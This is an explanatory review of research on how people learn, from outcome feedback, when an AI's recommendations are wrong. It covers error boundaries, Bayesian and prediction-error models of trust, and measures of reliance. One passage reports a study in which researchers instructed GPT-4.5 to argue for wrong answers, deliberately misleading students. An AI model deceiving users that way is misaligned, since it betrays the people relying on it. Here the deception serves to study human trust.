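# How People Learn Where an AI Fails by Seeing Whether It Was Right

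## What a user has to learn, and how outcomes teach it

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor using an AI system that predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after going home. For each patient, the system recommends for or against a follow-up programme, which is expensive but makes a return less likely, and the doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation. Later she finds out how the patient did. After a year, she trusts the system on elderly patients, say, and is warier with everyone else. She now has a view about which patients the system gets wrong, which its overall accuracy, 95% in the example, doesn't show.

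Researchers who study how people use computers call a picture like hers a mental model. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a person's internal representation of a system, which grows through use and helps the person predict what the system will do. A wrong mental model can do damage. In the paper's example, a programmer believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's "ignore" list, and so unintentionally sends sensitive data to an outside company. The narrower sense that matters here is the user's own working picture of when the AI is right and when it is wrong. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way, for a user's grasp of a system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors.

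Users can learn some of this from a manual, a colleague or the AI's own explanations. They can also learn it from outcome feedback, that is, by finding out after a decision whether the AI's recommendation was correct.

### The decision cycle

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) divides this kind of work into a four-step cycle that repeats with each case. A case arrives. The AI recommends an action, which may be wrong. The person accepts the recommendation or overrides it. An outcome follows, which depends on what the person did, what the best action was, and how much time or effort the decision took.

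Their experiment reduced the cycle to a game. Paid online workers labelled boxes on a simulated assembly line as defective or sound, with advice from an AI named Marvin. They could accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned them nothing. The researchers generated the rule for which boxes were defective at random, so that nobody could get better at spotting defects. Workers could benefit only from learning when Marvin was wrong, which depended on features they could see, such as size, shape and colour.

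The gap between what the worker expected and what happened, known as the prediction error, drives her learning. Suppose she thinks Marvin is 90% likely to be right about a small red circle. If Marvin is right, the result beats her expectation by only 0.1, so she has little reason to change her mind. If Marvin is wrong, the result falls short by 0.9, so she has a strong reason to change it. The mistake counts against Marvin in general, and also against Marvin on red things, small things, circles, and small circles of any colour. She needs to see more cases to tell which of these explains the mistake.

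An override pays zero whether or not Marvin was right, so she can't tell from the payment alone whether the override was necessary. The problem is worse in much real use, because feedback appears only after some decisions.

The user has to learn the AI's error boundary, which is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function *f* that takes a case *x* and the AI's answer *h(x)* and returns "true" if the answer is right. The error boundary differs from the AI's decision boundary, which is the line between its possible answers. For the doctor's system, the decision boundary separates patients it predicts will return from those it predicts won't. The error boundary separates correct predictions from wrong ones, and both kinds can occur on either side of the decision boundary.

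A failure region is a describable set of cases in which the AI errs much more often than elsewhere, such as "young patients with low blood pressure". Cues are the features that let a user recognise such a case. In the same notation, the user's mental model is a function *m(x′)*, which returns "true" for the cases where she trusts the AI. Here *x′* stands for the features she can see, which may differ from the ones the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his medicine even though this isn't in the electronic record.

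### How often, where and why

Suppose two AIs are each right on 90 cases in 100. One makes scattered errors, and the user can't see anything that distinguishes those cases from the rest. The other makes all ten of its mistakes on a single type of case, such as small circles. A user who knows only each AI's overall accuracy will treat them identically. She could do far better with the second AI if she learned that it fails on small circles.

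The same distinction appears in research on whether language models can judge their own answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) separates knowing the average error rate from knowing which specific answers are wrong, and shows that the average helps little. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means also withholding more than half of its correct ones.

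An AI's errors can follow a regular pattern and still look scattered to a user who can't see that pattern. Bansal and colleagues point out that two cases can differ for the AI but look identical to the person, who then sees the AI succeed and fail on what seems to be the same thing.

A user can know when a system fails without knowing why, or know how it works without knowing when it will fail. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a review of 88 studies, describes a long-standing split between models of how a system behaves and models of how it works inside. The worker who has noticed that Marvin fails on small circles can override it at the right moments even if she has no idea why it fails on them. Conversely, an explanation of how a system works may not help a user predict its failures. Knowing the cause helps mainly with new kinds of case. A doctor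 who knows that the system has no data on whether patients take their medicine can expect errors with those who don't, before she has seen it make any.

Seeing whether an AI was right is a poor way to learn why it fails. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. These students noticed the errors, and their average rating of how often the model said incorrect things was 5.6 on a 7-point scale. But even after four rounds of clear feedback, they rated honest error (5.7) about as likely an explanation as deliberate instruction to mislead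 (5.9), which was the true one.

### What the knowledge is worth

In the box game a worker gains 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, loses 16 for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for an override. Bansal and colleagues made the penalty large to imitate decisions where mistakes are expensive. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right about the case at hand, accepting earns on average

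4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

This is above zero only when *p* is above 0.8, so a worker who thinks a recommendation is 75% likely to be right should override it. On these terms, a failure region can be worth knowing about even if the AI is usually right there.

The 80% line depends on the payoffs. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule: accepting is the better choice when the AI's chance of being right is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). Here *a* is the person's chance of being right alone, λ is the cost of doing the task oneself, and a correct decision scores 1 while a mistake scores −β. In the box game, counting in units of 4 cents, β is 4, λ is 1 and *a* is 1, so the line is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. For a doctor who faces the same penalty but would be right only 85% of the time alone, at an effort worth half a unit, the line is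 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. She therefore needs to estimate her own accuracy as well as the AI's. The rule also simplifies the algebra by assuming that she is equally good at every case, which is unlikely in a clinic.

Under the box-game payoffs, the two 90% accurate AIs compare as follows, in average cents per trial.

| What the user does | Scattered errors | All errors on small circles |
|---|---|---|
| Always overrides | 0 | 0 |
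| Always accepts | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Overrides one case in ten at random | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Overrides exactly the small circles | no gain available | 3.6 |
| Overrides only half of the small circles | no gain available | 2.8 |
| Overrides the small circles and as many sound cases again | no gain available | 3.2 |

Always accepting earns 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.0 cents a trial. Knowing the failure region exactly earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because the user collects on every correct recommendation and never pays the penalty. If the errors are scattered, she can't average more than 2.0 cents, however long she practises. In the random row, the user knows that the AI is wrong one time in ten but not where, and by acting on this she earns less than she would by always accepting. In the last two rows, missing five small circles in every 100 cases costs her 0.8 cents a trial, while needlessly overriding ten sound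 cases costs 0.4. Drawing the failure region too narrowly therefore costs four times as much per case as drawing it too widely, since a missed error costs 16 cents and a needless override costs 4.

Overall accuracy still matters near the break-even point of 80%. If an AI is right 75% of the time, a user who always accepts its answers loses an average of one cent per trial, so she should override it unless she knows where it fails. In the companion study, Bansal and colleagues started Marvin at exactly 80%, where always accepting and always overriding both earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where it failed.

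### Measuring what a user has learned

Regret is the payoff a perfect user would have earned minus the payoff this user earned. In the box game, accepting a wrong label gives a regret of 16 cents, and overriding a right one gives a regret of 4 cents. Han and colleagues use the same measure with real machine translation. Participants see an AI's English translation of French speech, choose which sentences to send to a professional for retranslation, and score points if a separate question-answering program then answers a question about the passage correctly. If one of four sentences is bad, sending only that sentence scores 9 points. Sending two, including the bad one, scores 6, a regret of 3. Missing the bad sentence loses 6 points, a regret of 15. If regret falls from trial to trial, the user is learning, and a plot of regret across trials is one form of learning curve.

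Two rates together measure how well a user can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The hit rate is the share of the AI's right answers that the user judges to be right, and the false alarm rate is the share of its wrong answers that she judges to be right. Both are needed, because a user who calls every answer right scores 100% on each. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then a simulated AI's guess at the most common colour and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the guess was right and immediately saw whether they were correct. The colours were tied, so the confidence figure was the only useful cue. Among participants whose AI gave sensible confidence figures, the hit rate rose from 72% in the first ten of fifty trials to 90% in the last ten, and the false alarm rate fell from 48% to 18%.

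Together, the two rates give a measure of discrimination, which is how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones. One version, *d′*, converts both rates to a standard normal scale and takes the difference. For the group figures just given, *d′* is about 0.6 early and 2.2 late, where zero means no discrimination. When users give a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. If a user gives two right answers 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones 70% and 40%, the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing at random would give 0.5. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read explanations from language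 models of that time reached an AUC of only about 0.6, while the models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

Calibration error measures how far the user's probabilities are from the AI's actual accuracy. If she gives 90% to a set of answers and the AI is right on 70% of them, the gap is 20 points. The usual measure averages these gaps over all her confidence levels, weighted by how often she uses each. Good calibration doesn't imply good discrimination. A user who says "90%" to every answer from a 90% accurate AI has a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5, because she knows how often the AI fails but not where.

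Over-reliance means accepting recommendations that are wrong, and under-reliance means overriding recommendations that are right. If the AI is wrong on 10 cases and the user accepts its recommendation in 6 of them, she has over-relied in those 6 cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure reliance. In 20 of them, participants record their own answer before they see the AI's, so researchers can tell who changed their mind and who already agreed.

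These counts can mislead, though. A user of the scattered-error AI who always accepts will over-rely on one case in ten, even though no one could do better. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They split the lost payoff into the part caused by accepting too often or too rarely and the part caused by accepting in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. For example, a user of the small-circle AI might override 10 cases in 100, exactly the right number, but pick ten squares. She would earn 1.6 cents a trial instead of 3.6, and all of the loss would be discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants did accept somewhat too often,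 as the original researchers had suspected, but this lowered their payoff very little. Most of the loss came from accepting in the wrong cases.

### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

Asking people how far they trust the AI is much easier, but Raees and Papangelis conclude in their review that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on it in the right cases. Most of the studies they reviewed collect subjective ratings, often of trust or confidence, alongside behavioural measures. Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust guides how people rely on machines too complex to understand fully. But a single rating could hardly show whether they rely on the AI in the right cases, since two users might both give it 5 out of 7 when one earns 2.0 cents a trial and the other 3.6.

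People's ratings of an AI can also differ from how they use it. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just adopted its answer to the fifth question. The design partly explains this, because students were asked a fifth question they felt unsure about, and the researchers estimate that chance alone would produce a switch about 40% of the time. The ratings put the three groups in the right order, but barely separated an adviser that had always been right (4.1) from one that had been right half the time (3.9). *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found a similar gap outside a game. Students named invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust AI, but still relied on it heavily.

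## Learning how often the AI is right

The simplest thing a user can learn from outcomes is how often the AI is right overall. She can do this by keeping a rough count of successes and failures, without noticing any cues. But she usually already has a view of how accurate the AI is, so what she learns depends on how much each new outcome changes that view.

### How far one outcome should move a belief

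The usual benchmark is the Beta-Binomial model, which treats a starting belief as if it came from cases the user had already seen. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if she had watched 7 successes and 3 failures. If the AI then fails, her count is 7 successes in 11, so her belief should fall to 63.6%. A success would have made it 8 in 11, or 72.7%. In general, if her starting belief *p* carries the weight of *S* imagined cases, then after *c* successes and *f* failures her belief should be

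(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Someone who updates at half the Bayesian rate lowers her estimate only from 70% to about 67% after the same failure.

How far a belief should move after a failure depends heavily on the weight *S*. If the 70% rests on only 2 imagined cases, one failure should lower it to 46.7%, but if it rests on 100, the belief should drop only to 69.3%. A user who barely reacts to a failure may therefore be reasonable, if she had good grounds for her view. Each new outcome should also change the belief less as she gains experience. Someone who started with a weight of 10 and has since seen 100 outcomes should lower a 70% belief by only about 0.6 points after another failure.

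In the first example, a failure moves the belief by 6.4 points and a success by only 2.7. Anyone who thinks the AI is usually right will adjust more after a failure, because a failure is further from what they expected. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. The benchmark also predicts a larger change after failures, so this finding alone doesn't show that people overreact to errors, though they may overreact to errors on cases that look easy.

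### Slow updating

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people with this benchmark. Their 240 participants did ten trials on each of three tasks with what looked like a single multipurpose assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

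To measure how firmly each person held her starting belief, the researchers also asked her before each task what she would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what she would believe if it were wrong. Under the Beta-Binomial model, the gap between these two answers is 1/(*S* + 1), where *S* is the weight of her starting belief, measured in cases. A gap of 9 points implies a weight of about 10 cases, and a gap of 33 points implies a weight of 2.

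Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The slope relating their actual changes to the Bayesian ones was 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers included participants with less consistent answers. Participants adjusted too little even in the strictest version of the analysis, where the weights came entirely from their own forecasts of how they would react.

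Slow updating causes the largest errors when the starting belief is far off. The AI's true accuracy on the grammar task is 30%. If someone starts out believing it is 70%, with a weight of 10, and then sees 3 successes and 7 failures, her estimate falls to 50% under the benchmark and to 60% at half the Bayesian rate. Even the ideal learner is still 20 points too high after ten trials, so an experiment this short can't show where people would eventually settle.

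Participants whose belief in the AI was 20 points higher also had about 1.4 times the odds of letting it answer, while those with more confidence in their own ability were less likely to do so.

A reanalysis of the same data complicates the picture of steady but slow learning. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that 67.3% of the belief reports didn't change after an outcome. Among those that did, the slope was 0.949, close to the Bayesian rate. But selecting only the reports that changed raises the slope by construction, and Biswas and colleagues warn against reading it as near-perfect learning. An unchanged report can also hide a changed belief. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten will say 70% again after a success that should have raised her estimate to 72.7%.

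The reanalysis separates reports that changed from reports that didn't, but it doesn't sort people into learners and non-learners. Many participants' reports were best described as flat in one task but not in the others. Some participants never changed a report in all 30 trials. Their estimates were off from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Rounding can hardly account for an error that large, and the people who never changed a report had seen outcomes just as surprising as the others had. They may have learned nothing, or they may have stopped bothering with the slider.

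### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

In the original study, a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. This is partly because some people think well of AI whatever the task. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the 3-to-4-point increase shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, although each person supplied only two data points.

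The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, which allows a cleaner test of whether experience with one task affects expectations of the next. If the AI had been 10 points more accurate in the previous task, participants began the next one about 0.9 points more optimistic. On that estimate, participants who had just done the picture questions, where the AI was 90% accurate, would start about 5 points higher than those who had just done grammar, where it was 30% accurate. Experience with one task does seem to affect expectations of the next, but less than the headline figure suggests.

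The researchers treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. Participants didn't know that the three accuracy levels were unrelated. If AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, some carry-over is reasonable.

### Rival accounts of learning

The Beta-Binomial model gives every outcome the same weight, however long ago it happened. This makes sense if the AI's accuracy never changes, but developers update AI systems, and the conditions in which people use them change. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) tested whether people learn this way. They used data from three earlier experiments, in which 240 students classified ships on a simulated maritime display with advice from an automated aid. After each of 120 or 160 classifications, the students saw whether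 the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's reliability stayed at 75% in one of the eight conditions and shifted without warning in the others, for example between 95% and 55% every 40 classifications.

The researchers fitted eight models to each student's estimates and scored each model on its fit, with a penalty for complexity. One model, the baseline, assumed no learning. The table groups the models by the kind of learning they assume. The percentages are the lowest and highest shares across the eight conditions, counting only the 83% of students whose estimates clearly favoured one model.

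| Account | What the user does | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, at one or two speeds | Moves her estimate part of the way towards each new outcome | 26–61% |
| Memory sampling | Recalls a past outcome, usually a recent one, or an average of them | 0–43% |
| Stepwise change | Keeps her estimate until it looks wrong, then revises it | 9–37% |
| No learning | Keeps her starting estimate throughout | 7–47% |
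| Beta-Binomial | Counts all outcomes equally | 0–9% |
| Matching sequences | Recalls what followed the same run of outcomes before | 0–4% |

The two-speed version of the prediction-error account did best overall, coming first in seven of the eight conditions and second in the other. In its simple form, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *α* is the learning rate. Because *α* stays the same, recent outcomes always count for more than old ones. The two-speed version runs a slow and a fast learner side by side. The user reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed, and then she reports the fast one.

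Average values from one of the conditions show how this works. The slow rate is 0.03, the fast rate is 0.38 and the threshold is 35 points. Suppose both estimates start at 70%. After one failure, the slow estimate is 68% and the fast one is 43%. They are 25 points apart, which is below the threshold, so the user reports 68%. After a second failure, the estimates are 66% and 27%. They are now 39 points apart, so she reports 27%, as if the AI had broken down. A success then raises the fast estimate to 55%, close enough to the slow one for her to report 67%.

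The two-speed rule also ranked first in the condition where reliability never changed. Giving extra weight to the latest outcome was a mistake there, and arguably a slightly worse one than usual, because the aid got a preset number of classifications right in each block of ten. A failure therefore made the next answer slightly more likely to be correct, but the students tended to expect the opposite.

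The stepwise account seems to fit the many unchanged reports in the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, but the way researchers collect the estimates may produce some of the steps. Strickland and colleagues point out that in an earlier study favouring stepwise change, the slider started at the participant's last answer, so repeating that answer took no effort. In the ship task, the slider returned to 50% every time, and participants had to enter a new estimate.

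Recent events may also have more influence because older memories fade. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) simulated a user who keeps no running estimate of an aid's reliability. She stores each experience with the aid, including the situation, her choice and what happened. When she needs an estimate, she combines these memories, giving more weight to stronger ones. A memory's strength fades with the square root of its age, so an experience four times as old is half as strong. For an automated search aid that was right 70% of the time, the simulated user estimated 77% to 81%, depending on what information she saw about each case. In an earlier experiment, 16 people doing the same task gave average ratings of 74% to 82%. The researchers had developed the model on data from that experiment, so the match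 is weaker evidence than a match with new data would be. Because each memory includes the situation, the simulated user can estimate how reliable the aid is in cases like the present one as well as in general, which a single running estimate doesn't allow.

The influence of recent outcomes may depend on experiencing them one at a time. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810. All participants saw the same 24 rows of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided for each row whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. One group believed the rows showed an AI model's stock-market predictions, another a person's predictions, and a third rolls of dice.

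In the AI group, people counted on another success 56 percentage points more often when a row held mostly successes than when the researchers had swapped its successes and failures. The difference was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 for dice. For AI and human forecasters, the order of successes and failures hardly mattered. People were about as likely to count on another success after a row that ended in four successes as after the same row in reverse. With dice, they tended to expect the luck to turn. Order may have mattered so little because participants could see the whole row and didn't have to remember anything. A yes-or-no decision would also miss small shifts in belief that a slider picks up.

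### When reliability drifts

Weighting every outcome equally works badly when an AI gets steadily better or worse. Suppose its accuracy rises from 50% to 100% over six equal blocks of trials. A user who weights outcomes this way will end up believing that the AI is right about 75% of the time, although it no longer makes mistakes. If its accuracy falls from 100% to 50% instead, she will reach the same estimate, which will be far too high. Someone who gives more weight to recent outcomes would do better in both cases.

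Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested how trust changes as an automated system becomes more or less reliable. Across 300 trials, participants judged which colour dominated an image, with the help of the system's recommendation. When reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and declined. But trust also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, where reliability rose from 70% to 100%, trust increased. The researchers conclude that trust is hard to recover after a bad start, and that people should begin using a system only once it is reliable enough.

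None of the learning rules above would produce a lasting decline in the first improving group. If those participants had expected a good system, their belief should have dropped at first and then climbed. It didn't, probably because they couldn't see the improvement. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, say that the previous experiments gave participants no feedback on accuracy. They gave 80 people a similar task, with the two colours split 51 to 49, and showed them the right answer after every trial.

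With feedback, trust no longer declined, but it didn't follow reliability either. It stayed flat in both groups across all 300 trials, and was higher throughout in the group that had started with the reliable system. In the ship experiments, by contrast, estimates did move towards the aid's true reliability, though with a lag. But the two studies asked different questions. The students estimated the chance that the next answer would be correct, while Holland and Neyedli asked people how far they agreed that they could trust the system. People can notice that an aid has improved without changing their answer to the second question.

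Holland and Neyedli suspect complacency because participants' accuracy rose and fell with the system's, which suggests that they kept relying on it. But with images this hard, someone who can do little better than guess should follow any aid that is right more than half the time, so the flat ratings may have done participants very little harm.

### What a single figure hides

Suppose a user of the small-circle AI from the box game starts out correctly believing that it is right 90% of the time. It fails as often as she expects, so the running total never gives her a reason to look closer.

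Suppose she keeps a separate count for small circles, starting at 90% with a weight of 10. Two failures lower her estimate to 75%, below the 80% at which she should start overriding the AI. That takes about 20 trials, since only one case in ten is a small circle. If she updates at half the Bayesian rate, she needs a third failure, which takes about 30 trials. This assumes she already suspects that size and shape are the cues to watch.

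People keep something like a separate count of an AI's right answers for each topic, but they let results in one topic affect their estimates for others. In Kelly, Kumar and colleagues' *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they guessed how many questions another player had got right. Some participants were paired with a person and others with an AI based on language models of the time, which the researchers had chosen to match the human players' scores. Two-thirds of participants then saw the other player's actual score for the set, but not which answers were wrong.

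People who never saw a score expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3 questions in 12, but expected another person to beat them by only 0.8. Those who did see scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. They also learned something about the AI's strengths, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their later guesses better than one with a single general ability.

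But they expected the AI's abilities in different topics to go together far more than a person's, even after seeing scores that showed no such difference. Their estimates for the four topics stayed too close to the AI's overall average. For example, after the first round, participants with a weak AI lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their first guesses had already been too low. The AI's bad scores in the other topics had pulled these two estimates further from the truth. Participants saw only four scores per topic, so they might have separated the topics better with more practice.

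In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the same kind of inference one answer at a time. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a language-processing model could predict the change from the text of the two questions.

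This result and Kelly and colleagues' finding can both be true, even though they look like opposites. One answer is much weaker evidence than a score out of 12. On the Beta-Binomial benchmark, it should move a 70% belief by only 3 to 6 percentage points even when the second question is of exactly the same kind, and people often don't report changes that small. Two random questions from 79 tasks may also have nothing obvious in common, while four trivia topics all look like general knowledge.

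People generalise about an AI's abilities in ways that make sense to them, but its failures may not fit those expectations. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two AIs. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. A user of the first AI soon gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. A user of the second sees it handle advanced problems and concludes that it can do any maths. If she gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable calculus questions, a third of its answers are wrong, even though it can do everything the first AI can and more.

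The researchers then used their predictions of people's beliefs to estimate how well real language models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes mattered little, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers led people to trust them with questions the models got wrong.

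## Learning which cases the AI gets wrong

To learn where an AI fails, a user has to connect its mistakes to something she can see. Bansal and colleagues logged every decision in their box game and traced how one worker did this. In her version of the game, the AI, Marvin, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. She could see each object's size, shape and colour.

Early on, she accepted Marvin's label for a small red circle and lost 16 cents. She then started overriding small red circles, but she kept accepting Marvin's labels for small blue circles and paid the penalty three times before she learned to override those too. Then she accepted a label for a small red circle again. After that mistake, she overrode small circles of both colours and played perfectly. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45, about halfway through the game.

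The researchers could only infer her beliefs from her clicks. They think the last mistake made her put the earlier lessons together and see that colour didn't matter. She may instead have already known the full rule and briefly lost concentration.

For much of the first half, her mental model was over-fitted, meaning it left out cases that belong in the failure region, here the small blue circles. An over-generalised mental model includes cases that don't belong there. Hers would have been over-generalised if she had reacted to her first loss by overriding everything small. Someone who blames the wrong feature can make both mistakes. For example, a worker who decides that Marvin fails on small red things will override small red squares unnecessarily and still accept small blue circles.

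If a worker's model of Marvin's errors is over-fitted, it leaves out some of the cases Marvin gets wrong. She soon finds out, because she pays the penalty whenever she accepts Marvin's answer in one of those cases. If her model is over-generalised, she overrides Marvin in some cases it gets right. Each of these mistakes costs her less, but she may take longer to notice them, since an override pays the same whether or not Marvin was right.

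In principle, she could have found the rule with very little evidence. Suppose she knows that Marvin always fails on one kind of object and never on any other, and that some combination of size, shape and colour describes it. After one failure on a small red circle, seven descriptions are possible: small things, red things, circles, small red things, small circles, red circles, and small red circles. If Marvin then gets a small red square right, she can rule out small things, red things and small red things. If it gets a large red circle right, she can rule out circles and red circles. That leaves small circles and small red circles, and a failure on a small blue circle would show her that Marvin fails on small circles of any colour.

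So the right four outcomes are enough. The worker needed around 45 rounds, partly because she couldn't choose which objects came next and partly because nobody had told her that Marvin's errors followed a clean rule. Also, two of the four useful outcomes are successes, which are easy to ignore because she expects them.

### Errors outside the failure region

Workers' average regret fell as the game went on, so as a group they were learning. Bansal and colleagues then varied how closely Marvin's errors followed the rule. In three versions of the game, Marvin was always right outside the failure region, and was wrong inside it 100%, 85% or 70% of the time. In all three, the share of workers who chose the better action rose steadily, and the trend line reached 100%. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% of the time outside it, and the share stayed close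 to 50%.

These curves probably overstate how well workers learned. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the bottom quarter of performers to exclude people who weren't taking the task seriously, which left about 19. A worker who tried hard and never found the rule looks much like one who clicked at random, so this step may well have removed some people who tried and failed to learn. It also makes the flat curve in the fourth version more striking, because even the better performers there barely improved.

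Errors outside the region make learning much harder because they make each failure harder to interpret. Suppose the region holds a tenth of all cases. If Marvin fails only inside it, every failure is a clue to the rule. With the error rates of the fourth version, 100 cases would include on average 8.5 failures inside the region and 13.5 outside it, so most failures would mislead the worker. She could still find the region by comparing failure rates, since the rate is 85% inside and only 15% outside, but she would have to remember successes as well as failures for each kind of object.

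Workers in the fourth version also had less to gain from learning. Accepting a label outside the region earned them 4 cents on average in the other versions but only 1 cent in this one, because of the occasional penalty, so they gave up very little by overriding every label. The curve may therefore be flat partly because workers were being cautious, not because they were confused.

Workers also earned less when the region needed two descriptions instead of one (for example, red squares and small circles), and when the objects had more visible features.

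Real systems are probably more like the fourth version than the first. Bansal and colleagues point out that developers often prefer a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong, and that many outcomes depend on things no one has recorded. For example, a system that predicts hospital readmissions will sometimes be wrong even about the kinds of patients it handles best.

### Learning what stated confidence means

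Workers in the box game had to find out which features mattered. In their coloured-dots experiment, Li and Steyvers gave 200 people the right cue from the start, which was the simulated AI's stated confidence. They tested whether people could learn what it meant over 50 trials. The AI was right half the time, so anyone who gave the same judgement every time would score about 50%. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI, which differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy.

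| Version of the AI | Best rule for the user | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

The first three groups finished at almost the same level, although the overconfident AI misled people early on. They judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten.

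The reversed AI was much harder to learn. Participants started out worse than chance because they took high confidence as a sign that the AI was right. Their *d′* rose from about −0.4 to 1.0, compared with a final 2.2 in the standard group. The reversed group's averages combine people who worked out the reversal with people who never did. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who scored 60% or less over the last twenty trials as a non-learner. By this measure, 44% of the reversed group were non-learners, against less than 15% in the other groups. The cut-off is rough, since someone guessing at random would score above it about 13% of the time.

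To explain these results, Li and Steyvers propose that a user's judgement depends on two quantities, which she adjusts after every outcome. One is her baseline trust, *b*. The other is her sensitivity to the AI's confidence, *w*. If the AI's stated confidence is *c*, her belief *v* that it is right follows from

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

The expression on the right, log(*c* / (1 − *c*)), is the log odds of the stated confidence. It is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. A user with a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1 accepts the AI's stated confidence as accurate. A negative *w* means a user trusts the AI less when it is more confident.

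After each outcome, she changes both quantities in proportion to her prediction error:

new *b* = *b* + *α* × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α* × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)),

where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the same kind of rule that fitted the ship-classification data best, except that it adjusts the user's reading of a cue as well as her general opinion of the AI. The learning rate *α* can differ between *b* and *w*, and between successes and failures.

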